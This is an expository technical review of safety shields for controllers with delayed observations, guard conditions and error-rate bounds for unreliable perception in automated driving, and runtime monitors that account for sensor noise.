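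With the robustness shield, a delay of three rounds cuts the number of treasures by 37 percent and raises the number of interventions by 34 percent. More than half of the drop in treasures comes with the first round of delay. The robot has to keep further away from the place where it last saw the child, so it often can't take the direct route. The experiment has no unshielded robot for comparison, so it measures how much the delay reduces performance but not the full effect of having a shield.

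The controllability score brought little benefit. It reduced interventions at short delays, but at a delay of 3 the two scores performed almost identically. The pre-shield, which leaves the choice to the robot, let it collect more treasures but intervened more often.

The driving model is also more cautious because the team deliberately set its braking power low. At 2 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needs 49 metres to stop, compared with 14 in the earlier pedestrian example. A shield based on this figure will brake for many pedestrians whom the car could safely have approached much more closely.

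### Where the guarantee ends

Even these cautious models did not fully match the simulator. In the pedestrian scenario, the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action. By the argument above, this cannot happen in the model. Cano Córdoba and his colleagues attribute it to discretisation errors, which arise from rounding continuous positions and speeds to a grid. The car never violated the safety specification, but the proof did not guarantee its safety in those states.

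Cano Córdoba expects a finer model to make such cases negligible, but a finer model also makes the game much larger. Halving the step size for all four quantities in the two-car model multiplies the number of states by about 16. If the rounds also become half as long, a delay of one and a half seconds takes six rounds instead of three, and the number of queues rises from 27 to 729. Together, the two changes make the game about 430 times as large.

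Large games also produce large tables for the car to store. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that instead analyses only the next few rounds while the agent is running. But this analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits agents that can stop and wait, which a car in traffic often can't.

The thesis calls shielding "not ready to be implemented in today's technology" and lists three obstacles: the need for a deterministic model, excessive caution, and undefined behaviour when reality departs from the model. For the last obstacle, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback in advance, such as braking, but there is no proof that the car will then be safe.

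Probabilistic shields are a common way to reduce excessive caution. They block an action only if the risk of a later violation exceeds a threshold, so they can ignore very unlikely behaviour by other people. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba uses such shields for a parking car whose controller does come from reinforcement learning. Each nearby pedestrian gets a separate shield, and the car may take only actions that all the shields permit. In principle, the shields could leave the car with no permitted action, for instance if it had to brake for one person and accelerate away from another, but this never happened in his simulations.

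The guarantee becomes weaker, however, because small permitted risks can add up. In the survey's example, risk is limited to 10 percent over four rounds, so an agent can take a certain risky action at most once. A typical probabilistic shield allows the action every time, since the agent could still be careful afterwards. Cano Córdoba constructs a case in which every action passes a strict threshold, but the overall chance of staying safe can be made arbitrarily small.

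### Later work on delay

Fränzle has continued to work on the theory of delay, mainly with Martin Zimmermann of Aalborg University. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann, 2023) compares the games above with an older type that Hosch and Landweber introduced in 1972. In that type, one player has to reveal several moves in advance, so the delay helps the opponent, who can wait and look ahead. The paper shows that the two types are closely related, although Chen and colleagues had regarded them as fundamentally different. For the player at a disadvantage, a question about certain victory in one type can be translated into a question about the other.

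The translation let researchers apply decades of results on the older games to control with delays. It confirmed a conjecture by Chen and his co-authors that there is a decisive delay, at most exponential in the size of the game. A controller that can stay safe at this delay can stay safe at every longer one. Deciding whether a controller can do so is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

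The relation fails for the other player. Suppose the environment calls heads or tails in each round, and the controller wins only if it guesses every call correctly before hearing it. The controller has no strategy that is certain to win, and neither does the environment, because the controller might always guess correctly. If the environment calls at random, though, it wins with probability 1. The extended paper, *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023), constructs, for every rational probability, a game in which the controller's best strategy wins with exactly that probability. These games could provide a basis for shields that accept a small risk under delay, though the paper does not build such shields.

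Another line of work replaces fixed rounds with continuous time. Fränzle, Thomas Grosen, Kim Larsen and Zimmermann developed a monitor that checks timing requirements from observations that arrive late, in *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024). During a research visit to Aalborg in 2023, Fränzle and his hosts planned to study control with delays in continuous time. Larsen and Zimmermann studied this problem in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), written in Fränzle's honour.

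Their example is a conveyor belt on which a box passes a drill, a paint station and a piston, spending 8 to 10 seconds at each. The controller has to trigger the piston while the box is in front of it, but must give the command 13 or 22 seconds in advance. When the box reaches the drill, it is certain to be at the piston from 20 to 24 seconds later, so the controller can give the 22-second command then. If the box may spend as little as 6 seconds at each station, there is no time at which it is certain to be at the piston, and no strategy works.

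Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve all such games if any number of commands may be pending at once. If the number of pending commands has a fixed limit, they can translate the game into one without delay, which existing software can solve, though the computing time may grow doubly exponentially. Cano Córdoba and colleagues had suggested timed games as a promising way to build shields that don't depend on half-second rounds.

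## Guard conditions and fallback when perception is unreliable

The shields for delayed observations can handle information that is a second and a half old, but only if it was correct when observed. Learned perception is often wrong. Fränzle and Hein write that in poor visibility, object detection rates often drop below two thirds and classification accuracy easily falls below 90 percent. Human drivers cover well over a million kilometres between accidents with injuries, and the public and the authorities tend to expect automated vehicles to do even better. German approval rules, which *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines, require proof that a vehicle will not significantly endanger people beyond the risk typical of local traffic.

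Fränzle and Hein distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Existential uncertainty is about whether the system has detected every relevant object, and classification uncertainty is about whether it has recognised what each object is, such as a playing child or a waste bin. State uncertainty is about quantities such as distance and speed. The first two remain relatively high, and Fränzle and Hein don't expect better perception to solve this problem in the foreseeable future. They therefore turn to the guard condition, which combines many percepts.

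### Necessary and safe

Their main example is a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and could drive around it through the oncoming lane. The perception system divides the surroundings into a grid and labels each cell with the kinds of object it detects there. The guard has two parts:

g = necessary and safe

"Necessary" holds if any of ten cells ahead in the car's own lane contains an obstacle of any type. This condition tolerates many errors, because an obstacle usually fills several cells and detecting it in one is enough, and mistaking a tyre for a bin makes no difference. "Safe" holds if the oncoming lane contains no pedestrian up to 20 cells ahead, no car up to 40 and no motorcycle up to 60. For cars and motorcycles, it also covers a few cells behind the system's own car. In total, 635 percepts must all be negative. If each independently gave a false alarm once in a thousand times,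 an empty lane would look empty only 53 percent of the time.

If the guard is false or inconclusive, the car falls back to waiting behind the obstacle. In the architectures described earlier, a Simplex switch could keep the complex controller active only while a guard holds, and a shield could permit a particular action only if a guard holds.

All this assumes that a safe fallback exists. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* that a car at motorway speed often can't reach a safe state immediately, and at the highest levels of automation there is no driver to take over. Their monitor compares the objects that the camera and the laser scanner report in a zone around the car, and starts an emergency reaction if the two lists don't match. They tried this with a model car in a laboratory. The comparison can't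 reveal an object that both sensors miss.

When waiting is harmless, a vehicle can look again before it moves. In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), a robot repeatedly measures grid cells, and a gate separate from the route planner controls when it may make its next move. The experiments use stationary obstacles and give the robot its exact position, so they are much simpler than overtaking.

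### Bounding the error rate of a guard

Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023) use the error rates of a guard's percepts to calculate bounds on how often the system misjudges the guard. A condition's true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the system judges it true when it is true, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the system judges it true when it is false.

The calculation needs two assumptions. Under the Independent Labelling Assumption, an error in one percept does not change the chance of an error in another, once the actual contents of all the cells are given. The second assumption is that the error rate of each percept stays within known bounds, whatever the other cells contain. For two conditions φ and ψ that share no percepts, the team then derives rules such as

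TPR(φ and ψ) = TPR(φ) · TPR(ψ)

FPR(φ or ψ) = FPR(φ) + FPR(ψ) − FPR(φ) · FPR(ψ)

The other rates depend on which parts are true, so the analysis takes the worst case. Suppose each percept has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.2. The system recognises that "φ or ψ" is true with probability 0.98 if both parts are true and 0.88 if only one is, so the guaranteed TPR is 0.88. However, joining the percepts with "or" also raises the FPR to 0.36. Joining them with "and" instead reduces the FPR to at most 0.17, but the TPR falls to 0.72.

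The analysis derives an upper bound on the FPR of a whole guard from the worst situation in which the guard is false. It adds up the probabilities, in that situation, of all percept patterns that would make the guard look true. The bound is safe but pessimistic, since the worst situation may hardly ever occur.

### Guards that agree about the world but not about percepts

The 2023 analysis takes the guard as given, whereas Fränzle and Hein reword it to reduce its errors. They call two guards W-equivalent (world equivalent) if, under perfect perception, they always give the same result in every world that obeys a stated law. This law, or invariant, is the kind of knowledge about the physical world that Fränzle, in his SafeTRANS talk, wanted to bring into verification.

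In their example, the guard has to detect a flat obstacle in the 15 cells in front of the car. Obstacles that fill fewer than six cells are irrelevant, because the car can steer around them within its lane or drive over them. In the real world, therefore, either no cell contains a relevant obstacle or at least six do. With perfect perception, a guard that requires at least k detections gives the same result for every k from 1 to 6, so these guards are all W-equivalent.

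With imperfect perception, the threshold matters a great deal. Assume that each cell reports an obstacle with probability 0.85 if there is one and 0.2 if there isn't, that the errors are independent, and that an obstacle fills exactly six cells. The chance of a false positive on an empty road is then

FPR(k) = Σ C(15, i) · 0.2ⁱ · 0.8¹⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 15

where C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 15 cells.

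| Detections required (k) | Reports an obstacle on an empty road | Misses an obstacle of six cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.00015% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 0.0057% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

The figures follow from the paper's formulas, but the rate of missed obstacles printed in the paper for k = 2 is ten times as high, apparently by mistake.

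Raising k from 1 to 6 cuts the FPR from 0.965 to 0.061, well below the 0.2 of a single cell. The TPR falls from almost 1 to 0.834, about the level of a single cell, so the car misses one obstacle in six. That is tolerable for a guard that only permits an evasive manoeuvre, provided the car doesn't rely on the same condition for braking.

The trade-off is reversed when a guard requires an empty lane. Suppose the car may enter the 15 cells only if fewer than k of them report an obstacle. The dangerous error is now a missed obstacle, shown in the right-hand column. At k = 1, the guard allows entry to an occupied lane in only 1.5 cases in a million, but it also blocks entry to an empty lane 96.5 percent of the time. At k = 6, it allows 94 percent of the safe manoeuvres, but it also allows entry to an occupied lane in 16.6 percent of cases.

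Fränzle and Hein recognise this duality and note that a guard combining both kinds of condition may require compromises. For "safe", the rewriting they have in mind makes the guard more useful and less cautious by reducing needless refusals. The invariant may also be weaker there. If a pedestrian can fill a single cell, only k = 1 is W-equivalent to the original condition.

### Choosing the best version

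A threshold is only one way of rewriting a guard. The general task is to find, among all W-equivalent versions, the one with the highest TPR whose FPR does not exceed a limit θ that society accepts. (Two misprints in the paper obscure this: the definition of a false positive describes a false negative, and one formula places the limit on the TPR.)

Fränzle and Hein explain their method with three percepts and a guard that is true when exactly two of them are. By the invariant, it never happens in the world that exactly one is true. If the system perceives exactly one, it has made an error, and the designer is free to decide what the guard should return. There are three such patterns, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ record the choices, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each pattern set to 1 adds a fixed amount to the TPR and to the FPR, so both are linear in the choices. The task becomes an integer program,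 a standard type of optimisation problem:

maximise TPR(x₁, x₂, x₃)

subject to FPR(x₁, x₂, x₃) ≤ θ and each xᵢ equal to 0 or 1

The paper gives no numbers for this example, but the rates from the 15-cell example can be used instead. With all three choices at 0, the true positive rate is 0.63, and the guard gives a false positive in 10 percent of cases where none of the three conditions holds. Setting one choice to 1 raises the true positive rate to 0.70 on average and this false positive rate to 22 percent. Setting all three to 1 raises them to 0.84 and 48 percent.

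Sometimes no version of the guard is safe enough. If all three conditions hold, the guard should be false, but if perception misses one, exactly two remain, and the guard has to accept them. This happens in 33 percent of cases, so a limit of 30 percent for every situation could not be met. The solver would find no solution, and the designer would know that rewriting the guard alone cannot make the manoeuvre safe enough.

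The number of patterns doubles with each percept, and the authors consider the direct method impractical for much more than 20 percepts. The overtaking guard has 645. The authors propose grouping patterns with equal probabilities, so that the program only has to decide how many patterns in each group to set to 1. This works well if all cells have the same error rates. In a real car, distant cells probably have higher error rates, so there would be more groups, and they would be smaller.

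In 2024, the method was still being implemented as a student project and had no experimental results. The University of Oldenburg's *Publications*, which lists the group's work up to 2025, contains no later paper on rewriting guards, so the evidence still consists of small calculated examples.

### When errors come together

A guard that is wrong in 6 percent of cases falls far short of a road-safety target, partly because the example uses poor percepts. If cells err only 1 percent of the time in either direction, the same formulas give rates below 2 in 100,000 for both false alarms and missed obstacles at k = 4. A guard can therefore be hundreds of times more reliable than its percepts if their errors are independent.

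The cells' errors often aren't independent. Suppose that in 1 percent of cases, low sun makes all 15 cells report an obstacle at once. Then every threshold from 1 to 6 gives a false positive in at least 1 percent of cases, however accurate the cells are the rest of the time. If the sun instead hides everything in the oncoming lane, a guard that requires an empty lane will accept an occupied one in at least 1 percent of cases. This calculation is not in the paper, but it shows how much the result depends on independence. Fränzle and Hein include general visibility, such as the absence of dense fog, among the conditions a guard may check. That would help in these cases if the car could detect the glare.

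The authors expect dependence between neighbouring cells and leave its analysis to future work. They argue that the effects should be similar in kind because real objects are also connected, which allows further inferences about which patterns of percepts are plausible. Similarly, they argue that correct percepts tend to last longer than false ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither gives a number to compare with θ.

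They also state that the gains become exponentially better on a finer grid. This is right if errors in different cells are independent. If each cell is split into four, the obstacle fills 24 of 60 cells, and a guard that requires 24 detections has an FPR of about 0.03 percent and a TPR of about 92 percent. But smaller cells lie closer together in the camera image, so their errors are more likely to coincide. In the extreme case where the four parts of a cell are always right or wrong together, splitting the cells leaves both rates unchanged.

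Other researchers have dealt with dependence more directly. *The missing link* (2021) considers a car turning left that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle in several images in a row. Because the error repeats, the car misjudges the vehicle's speed and makes a dangerous turn. The safety argument therefore needs a separate formula linking errors in single images to errors in sequences, and this formula may differ with driving conditions.

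*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) avoids the question by counting whole environments instead of cells. It guarantees that in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new environments, a robot's perception makes no safety-relevant misdetection during the run. Errors within an environment may depend on each other in any way. However, the calibration environments must come from the same source as the new ones, and a single safety-relevant misdetection makes the whole environment count as a failure.

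### Monitoring under measurement noise

Fränzle's recent work with Bernd Finkbeiner, Florian Kohn and Paul Kröger treats state uncertainty in more detail. They study monitors, programs that compute quantities from sensor readings and raise an alarm when a quantity exceeds a limit. In *Stream-Based Monitoring Under Measurement Noise* (2024), Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues introduced RLola, a language for specifying monitors that account for sensor errors.

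RLola represents each unknown error by a slack variable ε, which stands for some number between −1 and 1. A reading x that may be off by up to 10 becomes x + 10ε. Subtracting this expression from itself gives exactly 0, whereas intervals like those in iSAT would give the range from −20 to 20.

The team also separates a sensor's constant calibration error from random errors that differ with each reading. In one example, a warehouse robot measures the distance it travels with a calibration error of up to 0.9 and a random error of up to 0.1. If it takes ten steps out and ten steps back, the calibration errors cancel and its position is uncertain by 2 units, whereas interval arithmetic would give 20.

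Each random error needs a new symbol, so the monitor's memory can grow without limit. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, solve this by merging symbols in a way that may enlarge the set of possible states but never excludes the true one. The monitor raises an alarm when more than a chosen share of the possible range lies beyond the limit. The team proves that if that share is at most one half, the merged version raises every alarm that the exact calculation would, though it also raises some false ones. In simulated robot runs, the best merging method had a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for simple boxes. In a separate test, all the methods needed less than 100 microseconds per reading, fast enough for use in a moving vehicle.

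A monitor that has to answer at once can still miss violations. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with two readings that could each be consistent with a robot staying inside its permitted area, but one requires a positive calibration error and the other rules it out. An SMT solver finds the contradiction by examining the whole recording. On a recording of about 5,500 events from a car's emissions test, however, the solver did not finish within an hour, while the live monitor in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* took about 0.11 seconds on average.

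In *Abstract Scene Graphs*, Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) instead monitor how the objects in a traffic scene relate to each other, which is close to what the overtaking guard checks. RLola assumes that every reading arrives and that its error stays within known bounds. It can allow for a pedestrian who is half a metre from her reported position, but not for one the network misses, because there is no reading to correct.
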